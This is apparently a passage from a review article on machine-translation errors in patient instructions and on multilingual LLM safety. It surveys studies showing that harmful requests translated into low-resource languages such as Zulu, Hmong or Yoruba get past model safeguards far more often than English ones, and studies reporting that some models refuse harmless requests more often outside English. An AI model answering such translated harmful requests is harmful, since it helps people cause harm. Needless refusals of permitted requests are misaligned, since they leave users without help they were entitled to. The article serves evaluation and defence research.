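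**Substitution.** Most of the published examples are substitutions, often because a word has two meanings. In the Albanian instructions, Google Translate turned "dates" into "appointments". In Taiwan, a relative stumbled over the Chinese for "kidney index", a measure of how well the kidneys work. The word for "index" begins with the character for "finger", and Google Translate produced a sentence about the index finger of the patient's kidney, which a Japanese doctor would at least recognise as a mistake.

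Grammatical errors are harder to notice. Feinberg and colleagues quote a passage in which "every morning even if you don't have a headache" was translated as "if you don't have a headache every morning". They don't say whether the app or a person translated it. Without "even", not having a headache becomes a condition for taking the medicine, so a patient might skip it on days with a headache.

*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in a Bengali booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer. The English read "The medicine will help you to: Kill as many myeloma cells as possible". Google Translate turned the second part into an instruction to the patient. In English, "kill" has the same form after "to" as it does in a command, but Bengali uses different forms, so a translator has to work out which one the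 writer meant. Both errors would be classed as substitutions under Flores's types, which would not show that grammar caused them.

**Editorialization.** None of the published examples shows a machine adding its own opinion to a translation. A dedicated translation model is unlikely to do so, but a chatbot might. Chao and colleagues told GPT-4o to give only the translation, without recommendations, so their study can't show whether it would otherwise have added opinions.

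**False fluency.** "Poetry" for "sensation" fits this type, although it is also a substitution. The name is misleading for machines because an interpreter who makes up words may also speak haltingly, which can alert the listener, while a machine can write smoothly and still be wrong. A machine can also preserve meaning well but sound less fluent. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice app built at the researchers' own university on scripted conversations in English and Spanish. The app scored 4.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning, close to the interpreters' 4.82, but only 3.72 for fluency, compared with their 4.86, so listeners who judged it by its delivery would have trusted it too little.

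Some machine errors fit none of the five types. Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) untranslated in both the Portuguese and Albanian instructions, so a patient might not know which doctor to call. Some chatbots also answer in the wrong language.

### When the chatbot interprets and decides

The comparison with interpreters fails when a patient asks a chatbot for advice. An interpreter passes the patient's words to a clinician, who can ask again if something sounds odd. A chatbot interprets the question and gives the medical answer itself, so there may be no one else to notice a misunderstanding. Nápoles and colleagues counted answering on the clinician's behalf as an interpreter error, but a chatbot is supposed to answer. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the advice is right as well as whether the words match.

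In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same 12 questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one question, a patient who felt well after two months of tuberculosis treatment asked whether to stop. The correct answer is no, because treatment lasts six months and stopping early can lead to drug resistance. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

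Five small models, which can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading Google model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it didn't help them in Hausa, and one of them mostly produced no answer. Another small model tended to refuse, and a third gave many of its answers in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Other answers were fluent, confident and wrong, and a patient is more likely to act on those than on nonsense.

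The two raters disagreed about harm, much as reviewers of interpreters have. One counted an unintelligible answer in an emergency as harmful, because the patient would not learn to seek help, and the other usually did not. The first count classed 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful. After the researchers settled on a rule, the figure was 25%, compared with 5% in English.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the small models are the problem, not Hausa. But the same models answered well in English, so the failure requires both a small model and Hausa. The study also included only one large model, and technical faults left some of its answers missing, so its results are weak evidence about other large models. The scores don't show whether the small models misread the questions or understood them but couldn't write the answers. Researchers could separate the two by asking each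 model to translate the question into English before answering.

Checking a model's own confidence may not catch the errors. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* (2026) measured how well the probability that models assigned to their own words separated right answers from wrong ones. The results ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking with a second app may not help either. In the Taiwan study, Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app, gave identical translations for 87% of exchanges, because UD Talk relies mainly on Google's technology.

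Patients may not notice the errors. Hibbs and colleagues gave 121 Bengali readers in London either the Google translation of the myeloma booklet, which had 11 errors that changed the meaning, or a professional translation, which had one. The two groups rated the clarity of the language about equally. Only 16.4% of those who read the machine translation and 15.0% of those who read the professional one understood that the treatment could prolong life but not cure the disease. So few people in either group understood this that the study could hardly have detected any harm from the extra errors.

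Most of the participants later took part in a simulated consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Afterwards, 35% of those with an English consent form understood the aim of the treatment, compared with 60% of those with a form in both languages. They had seen the material once before, so the consultation may not account for all of their understanding. But it had let them ask questions, and those with the bilingual form could check the interpreter's words against it.

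## Do translated requests still get past safeguards?

Machine translation can get a harmful request past a model's safeguards even when it is too poor for hospital use. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into 12 languages. They labelled GPT-4's answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful help with under 1% of the requests in English, compared with 79% in low-resource languages.

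The 79% is the share of requests that got past the safeguards in at least one of four languages. The success rates for individual languages are lower and vary widely.

| Language | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The average for a single low-resource language is 35%. If success in one language had nothing to do with success in another, the chance of getting through in at least one of the four would be:

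1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 0.84

The actual 79% is close to that, so a refusal in Zulu was little help in predicting how GPT-4 would respond to the same request in Hmong.

GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, even though Hmong looks safer than Zulu in the first column. Most of its answers were unclear, such as when it repeated itself or translated the request into English instead of responding to it. If GPT-4 had known more Hmong and had the same safety training, it would presumably have given more harmful help.

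Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and the older model behind ChatGPT on 315 harmful requests, which native speakers had translated into nine languages. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, and high-resource if it made up more than 1%. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 3.6% and 10.2%. Both models were about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one. In English, both rates were below 1%.

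These requests contained no added trick, so people could also send requests like them without meaning to get past a safeguard. One of the paper's examples is a question about self-harm, which may come from someone who is in danger. ChatGPT handled it safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer it unsafely in Thai and Swahili.

The team also tested deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards by adding a widely shared English jailbreak text to the requests. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose to 28% for English requests and averaged 41% for the other languages. Translation still raised the rate, but the jailbreak text accounted for most of it, and the rate no longer rose steadily as the languages became rarer.

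The two studies' results are closer than their overall rates of 79% and 10%. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4, and they got almost the same result for Bengali, 13.3% and 12.7%, although one used machine translation and the other human translators. (Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, so their 79% excludes it.) If an attack counts as successful when it works in any of the three low-resource languages that Deng and colleagues tested, GPT-4's rate rises from 10% to 23%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of languages, since Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani have much less digital text than Bengali.

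### Bypass rates in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the largest recent test, compared ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It reports a *bypass rate*, the share of requests a model handles safely in English that it answers unsafely in another language.

Suppose that model A receives 100 harmful requests. It answers 10 of them unsafely in English and 36 in Zulu, and 9 of those 36 are among the 10 that also failed in English. Its attack success rate in Zulu is 36%. Its bypass rate is:

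(36 − 9) / (100 − 10) = 27 / 90 = 30%

The ten models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The bypass rate is the share of requests that a model handled safely in English but failed to handle safely in translation.

Some bypasses would occur even if language made no difference, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers borderline requests unsafely one time in five in every language. Of the borderline requests it answered safely in English, it would answer about a fifth unsafely in Zulu, and about a fifth unsafely on a second attempt in English. Researchers can estimate how many bypasses are due to this variation by running the English requests twice.

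Bypass rates are also a poor way to rank models, because each model's rate is based on a different set of requests. Suppose model B answers 40 of the 100 requests unsafely in English, and 15 of the remaining 60 unsafely in Zulu. Its bypass rate is 25%, which looks better than model A's 30%. But model A's rate covers 90 requests, including 30 harder ones that model B failed in English. If model A fails 12 in Zulu of the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English, its bypass rate on those requests is 20%, lower than model B's 25%.

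| | All requests the model handled safely in English | Only requests that both handled safely in English |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27 of 90 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Model B | 15 of 60 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Model B ranks higher by the first method and model A by the second, though their answers are the same in both cases. Something like this presumably explains why nine of the ten models in Migone's study change rank across three ways of taking English safety into account. If a company chose a chatbot by its place in such a ranking, its choice would depend mostly on the method used. It might also choose model B, which gives harmful help with 40% of English requests.

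The bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and these were broadly the same for all the models. Machine translation also tends to fail in those families, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern comes from weak safety training and how much from garbled requests. Garbling can't explain everything, because the order of the families from weakest to strongest differed somewhat between models, and this variation remained after every control in the study.

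Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same test, with ten models and 79 languages, and names the language families. Welo Data (2026) later announced a conference talk by Migone on the findings. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu) and Nilo-Saharan languages (such as Luo) than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If a model gave unsafe answers to 30% of requests in the Indo-European group, the rate in the other two families would be 41% to 45%. A language's usual order of subject, verb and object made no meaningful difference, and the company attributes the gap to how much data each family has.

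Welo Data sells multilingual training data and safety testing, so alarming results are good for its business. Its test included controversial and harmless requests as well as harmful ones, in categories such as medical advice and misinformation. Some of the "unsafe" answers may therefore be much milder than help with a serious crime, which could partly explain the high rates. An automatic grader labelled the answers. The company says its labels closely matched those of human experts, but a close match in English or Spanish would not guarantee one in Luo.

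A few of the models in the company's account gave many unsafe answers in every language, so the gap between English and the other languages was small. Others were strict in English but 20 to 25 percentage points less safe on translated requests. Someone who compared only the gaps would prefer the first group.

### One model, three results in Yoruba

Llama-3.1-8B, the small Meta model tested in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, had a bypass rate of 9.3% (35 out of 375), less than half the lowest figure in the 79-language study. This is the same as its attack success rate in the five non-English languages, because it handled every English request safely.

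Most of the 35 unsafe answers were to requests that came with a passage of background text. Of these requests, 24 out of 125 (19%) got an unsafe answer, compared with 11 out of 250 (4%) plain requests. A longer text gives the translation software more chances to distort something, and it may also make the harmful part less obvious.

The paper tests whether chance could explain the difference from English and reports a p-value of 0.0013. But the test treats the 375 answers as independent, even though they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. If a few awkward requests failed in several languages, the evidence is weaker than it appears.

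The paper also compares its 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the drop. That comparison is unfair, because the 79% was measured with four attempts allowed per request, in rarer languages. GPT-4's 10.2% in the study by Deng and colleagues is a fairer comparison, and it implies hardly any progress. Neither comparison shows much about progress, though, because both set Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, against GPT-4, the strongest of its day.

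Two other teams tested the same Llama model in Yoruba and got very different results. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), the model complied with 82.9% of 572 translated requests, compared with 7 unsafe answers out of 75 (9.3%) in the *Translational Note*. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the success rate of attacks on the model was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

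The requests differed, and so did the model's behaviour in English. It gave no unsafe English answers in the *Translational Note*, but its English rate in the red-teaming study must have been at least 23%, because the Yoruba rate was 23 points lower. The measures also differed. The 82.9% is a rate of compliance, judged by a guard model from English translations of the answers, and it might include muddled replies that neither refuse nor help. The *Translational Note* counted only answers that its guard model labelled unsafe. The red-teaming study attributes its low Yoruba rate to the model's poor understanding of the language.

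All three results could therefore be roughly right if the model seldom refuses in Yoruba but also seldom produces anything useful. If so, it is safe only because its Yoruba is poor, and a version with better Yoruba could be more dangerous. The guard model in the *Translational Note* may also have missed harmful answers because its own Yoruba was poor.

### Some models have almost no gap

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with translated harmful requests. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian rate may be lower because the language is similar to Russian, which has plenty of text. Tajik is a variety of Persian, which also has a good deal of text, yet the model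 complied most often in Tajik. Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian the Arabic one, which may have kept the model's training on Persian from carrying over. Because these are compliance rates, some of the 92% may be muddled answers.

Newer open models can be far better at resisting translated requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates on these requests for eight such models, and the table shows four of them in five languages.

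| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Olmo-32B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| Amharic | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Bengali | 0.3% | 0.4% | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| Czech | 0.2% | 0.3% | 11.3% | 1.7% |

Qwen-27B and gpt-oss (an open model from OpenAI) stayed below 1% in all five languages. Olmo-32B did worse in Albanian and Bengali than in English, as expected, but slightly better in Amharic. Llama-70B did worst in English.

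The low Amharic rates may be unreliable. Another model in the study, Apertus-70B, repeated itself endlessly on most Amharic requests, and its 9.0% score covers only the answers the researchers could grade. Those answers are unlikely to be a fair sample, since they probably came from the requests the model understood best.

Commercial models differ in the same way. In the red-teaming study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English and 1 point lower in Pidgin. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports that single translated requests in four African languages mostly failed against commercial models, and that poor translation limited their success.

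A model that still refuses harmful requests in translation may also refuse more harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One of them refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, so a study that measured only attack success would have found almost no problem. But it also refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

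### What developers test

Developers have since replaced most of the commercial models in these studies, including GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Claude model that Marx and Dunaiski tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's newest models on 9 November. If the 79-language study uses the answers that Welo Data described in 2025, its ten models are also at least a year old. Results for open models such as Llama-3.1-8B stay relevant for longer, because anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep running it.

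For current models, the developers' own tests matter more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. The summary of these results doesn't separate English from other languages, and a combined figure can hide a large gap. If one test request in 20 were in a low-resource language and a model answered a fifth of those unsafely, they would add only one percentage point to its overall rate of unsafe answers.

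The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and serious cyber risks are especially concentrated in English.

The brief also says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the separate classifiers around it, or both. Most of the studies above can't answer that. A commercial chatbot's refusal might come from either, while an open model usually runs without a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Anthropic is well placed to do this because Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If Fable and Mythos both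 gave harmful answers to translated requests in those fields, the model and the extra safeguards would both have failed. If only Mythos did, the safeguards would be working in that language and the weakness would be in the model's training.

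## How much of the gap is due to language?

If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, its safeguards may be weaker in Swahili, but there are other explanations. The translator may have turned the request into a harmless one. The request may mention something that means little outside the United States. It may be so borderline that the model answers it half the time in any language. Or the automatic judge that labels the answers may have misread the Swahili.

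The model may also be unsafe in every language. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 small models with plain harmful requests, and 37% of the models gave harmful answers more than half the time. When such a model gives harmful help in Swahili, little of the failure is due to the language.

A developer would fix each of these problems differently, but an attack success rate lumps them together.

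### Separating the causes

Examiners face a similar problem, because a pupil can fail a question through weakness or because the question is hard. Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, separates the two by comparing many pupils on many questions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied it to language models. They used the 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had collected in English and nine other languages. They put each request ten times to 16 commercial models from five developers, at up to four settings of randomness per model. This gave 61 model configurations and 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 labelled safe or unsafe. Their equation for the chance of a safe answer is:

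P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | A function that turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so 0 becomes 50% |
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder this language makes every request |
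| τ | The *cross-lingual safety gap*: how much harder this one request is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. In other languages, the pattern of failures determines which term changes. If one model does badly on most Swahili requests, its δ falls. If every model handles a request safely in English but not in Swahili, that request's τ rises.

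If α = 1, θ = 1, δ = 0, β = 0 and γ = 0.2, and there is no cross-lingual safety gap (τ = 0), the chance of a safe answer is σ(1 − 0.2) = σ(0.8), or 69%. Raising τ to 1.5 lowers the chance to σ(1 − 1.7) = σ(−0.7), or 33%. The model and the language are the same in both cases. The average α in the study was 2.72, at which the same change in τ would cut the chance from 90% to 13%.

The equation can't fully separate a hard language from models that are weak in it. Adding 0.3 to γ for Swahili and 0.3 to every model's δ in Swahili leaves every probability unchanged, so the split between γ and δ depends on the researchers' statistical assumptions. The same problem arises between γ and τ. Zhang and colleagues dealt with it by picking 40 "anchor" requests that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and holding their τ close to zero.

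In simulations, this method usually picked good anchors. But when half the simulated requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of its anchors were bad, worse than the 50% expected from random picks. The choice of English as the reference also matters. When the researchers used other languages as the reference, any two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. A single request's τ is therefore a rough guide to which requests to examine for problems.

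A more direct way to judge how much language matters is to test how well it predicts whether an answer will be safe. Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Score |
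|---|---|
| Language | 0.53 |
| Model configuration | 0.70 |
| Model configuration and language | 0.71 |
| The equation without τ | 0.89 |
| The full equation | 0.94 |

Predicting from the language alone is barely better than guessing, and adding the language to a prediction based on the model configuration hardly helps. Predictions improve much more when they account for the specific request. Adding τ improves them further, so language matters, but mostly for particular requests. The result might be different for a wider range of languages. The ten here don't include Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where GPT-4 did worst in 2023, and the study covers hardly any open models that people can download.

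### Models that are least safe in English

Another reason language predicts so little is that it affects models in opposite directions. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, but counting each model once gives a similar share (six of 16).

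Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek was also weak in English, but its overall rate was only about 3%, so this matters much less. OpenAI's models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

On a second set of requests, called XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. Eight Grok configurations dropped out of this group and eight from OpenAI joined it, so whether a model is least safe in English depends partly on the requests.

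Human labels also provide some evidence. In the government exercise, Vij and colleagues found that both open models had weaker privacy safeguards in English than in other languages. The share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percentage points lower than in the best other language for one model and 14 points lower for the other.

Zhang and colleagues don't know why this happens. The requests were originally written in English, but a loss of clarity in translation would not by itself make Grok safer outside English and OpenAI's models less safe, because every model received the same translations.

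### Bad translations

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ. On three of the four automatic quality measures, better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of around −0.1, which gives 1% when squared.

Native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and 66 more with noticeable problems. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones, so bad translations did matter, but there were too few of them to explain much of the total variance.

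Six of the 50 largest gaps came with severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, "hot-wire" a car became "warm" a car, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a slang verb for drugging someone's drink came out as secretly drinking it.

Errors like these can make safeguards look worse than they are. The judge labelled 57% of the answers to the Bengali car request unsafe, although explaining how to warm a car does not help anyone steal one. The judge's scale ran from a full refusal to a full violation, with no score for a useful answer to a harmless question. Some of the English originals raise the same problem. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

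The car request also distorts another of the study's findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, especially theft. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest gaps, with an average τ of 4.0, but at least eight of these are versions of the car request. Without them, the average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the figure for discrimination, which the paper describes as a more abstract harm than theft. Mistranslation may not explain all of the car request's effect, though, because its τ in Thai was 7.9, nearly as high as the 8.2 in Bengali, and the Thai version is not among the six severe mistranslations.

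Native speakers examined 30 other requests that had large gaps despite perfect translations, and thought 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One was for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. This is only weak evidence that culture contributes to the gaps, because each language had one rater and there was no comparison group of ordinary requests.

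In two other studies, translation errors affected the results in opposite directions. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) examined 19 supposedly harmful requests that models had answered in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. Marx and Dunaiski found that using human translators instead of machine translation raised the success rate of harmful conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30%, so poor machine translation had made the models look safer than they were. If bad translations raise τ for some requests and lower it for others, the effects partly cancel out in a correlation, so the 1% may understate how much translation matters.

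### Errors by the judge

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested judges directly in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They gave six language models the same answers to judge in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, so any change in the verdict came from the judge or the translation. For requests about violence and other crime, each judge's safety verdicts agreed across languages 85% to 97% of the time.

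Judges were less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe, while the other judges rated most of it safe, and Haiku's verdicts agreed across languages only 80% of the time. Verdicts from Command-A, a Cohere model, agreed 99% of the time, but this was because it gave almost everything the same label. After correction for chance, its agreement was 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

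A judge's strictness can have little effect on a comparison between languages, but only if the judge is about equally strict in each one. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two judges label the same answers from a Gemini model. The first labelled 6.4% of them unsafe and the second 17.4%, yet the estimated effect of translating part of a request changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The two judges agreed far better on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was unsafe, so refusal rates from different studies are probably easier to compare than rates of unsafe answers.

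Zhang and colleagues checked their judge on 300 answers, and two of them agreed with it 93% and 97% of the time. The sample had only 30 answers per language, and in most languages the checkers read them through Google Translate. Switching the judge to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o mini's measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three judges disagreed on 16% of answers in Javanese and 9.5% in English. They disagreed on 18% of the answers behind the 100 largest gaps, compared with 10% of the rest. Some of those gaps may therefore be due to judge errors, but all three judges gave the same label to most of the answers behind them.

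Judges are not always worse in languages with less text. In the government exercise, human annotators disagreed with the judge on less than 5% of answers in Swahili, far below the rate in Japanese. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and native speakers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the only labels were safe and unsafe. Researchers therefore need to check each judge in each language. Using several judges would help too, but only one of the 33 studies in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* combined different judges' verdicts into a single label.

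### When misunderstanding looks like safety

A judge can correctly label an answer harmless when the model has failed to understand the request. When Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it sometimes mistook a request for a computer script for a request for the script of a play.

The best evidence comes from *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, which put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. The researchers wrote 228 of the requests to reflect conditions in Nigeria and adapted the rest from existing tests. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 120 answers from each model. They judged separately whether an answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

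| Model | Refused: English, Yoruba | Harmful: English, Yoruba | Understood: English, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69%, 55% | 13%, 6% | 98%, 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47%, 1% | 18%, 41% | 50%, 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38%, 0% | 16%, 31% | 74%, 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21%, 0% | 34%, 11% | 82%, 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34%, 1% | 13%, 1% | 99%, 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5%, 0% | 60%, 25% | 68%, 28% |

Qwen3-32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests and refused almost none, so its rate of harmful answers, the lowest of any model in Yoruba, is not a sign of safety. In Pidgin, it understood 87% of the requests, and 28% of its answers were harmful, more than twice the English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood nearly all the requests and refused more than half, so its low rate is a sign of safety.

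The figures for Aya 101, a model from Cohere built to cover 101 languages, show how misunderstanding can hide a weakness. If every harmful answer came from a request the model understood, then:

share harmful = share understood × share of understood requests answered harmfully

Aya 101 gave harmful help with 60% of requests in English and 25% in Yoruba. The whole drop came from understanding fewer requests, 28% in Yoruba compared with 68% in English. When it did understand a request, it was about as likely to give harmful help in Yoruba (89%) as in English (88%).

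The assumption doesn't hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% of requests in Yoruba but understood only 8%. It sometimes just repeated the request, and repeating an insult may count as harmful. Still, different teams reported three conflicting Yoruba results for this model, and a model that refuses no requests and understands almost none could easily produce all three.

The scores for understanding are also flawed. GPT-4o mini was marked as understanding only 50% of the English requests but 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, which is close to the 50% it was marked as not understanding. The annotators may have counted its refusals as not understood, since a curt refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request. But they can't have done this consistently, because Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English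 requests and still scored 98% for understanding.

Zhang and colleagues found much less misunderstanding. They checked only Grok, and put its rate at 2.2% across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, with the highest rate, 4.0%, in Javanese. But they used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the checker, and their definition of misunderstanding was narrow. It covered only answers calling the language unreadable, answers in an unrelated language and answers that clearly missed the topic. They counted any refusal as understanding, even if Grok had recognised only one alarming word.

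The true rate is therefore probably higher, but it would have to be far higher to explain why Grok looks safer outside English. Suppose that Grok treats every request it understands as it would in English, and that misunderstood requests never produce harm. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, so the share of Bengali requests it misunderstood would have to be:

1 − 12.3 / 22.0 ≈ 0.44

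The figure for Javanese is about 30%. A large commercial model is unlikely to misunderstand 44% of Bengali requests, so Grok probably does refuse more often in Bengali.

Differences between the models probably explain most of the gap between the two studies. In the Yoruba study, the same annotators, working in the same language, scored understanding at anywhere from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* supports this. It gave ten models the same test, which was to summarise in English what a harmful request was asking for. Four small open models managed this for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The larger open models and the commercial ones managed 60.1% to 94.7% in those four languages.

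In the main experiment, each request included a link to a web page containing harmful material. When the small models opened the page, their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages, though they did not refuse more often. With copyright requests excluded, the rate stayed about the same for requests the models had understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% for requests they had not understood. Automatic judges assigned these labels, and no native speaker of the four languages checked them.

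The commercial models, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often in the same four languages (60.7%) than in English (46.5%), although they understood far more of the requests than the small models did.

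## Does the model see the harm and answer anyway?

When a model understands a harmful request and answers it, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that doesn't detect harm in Swahili needs more training in Swahili, while one that detects it but rarely refuses might need only a small adjustment. Anyone with a copy of an open model can look for the difference by recording its internal activity as it processes a request.

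### Reading harm from a model's activity

A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers in each. Harmful requests tend to shift many of these numbers in a similar way, though no single number stands for harm.

To find that shift, researchers give the model many harmful and harmless requests, average its activity for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the *harmfulness direction*. A new request's score is how far its activity lies along this direction.

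With only two numbers instead of 3,584, the harmful average might be (4, 3) and the harmless average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activity (3, 2) scores:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

Harmful requests score 4.8 on average and harmless ones −0.2, so this request looks more like the harmful ones. Researchers then measure *separation*, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

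A model may not refuse a request even when the request scores high for harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction in a model's internal activity for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

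### Recognised but not refused

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) applies the method to three small open models in 23 languages. It groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl, using the same cut-offs as Deng and colleagues. The models refused harmful requests much less often in the six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

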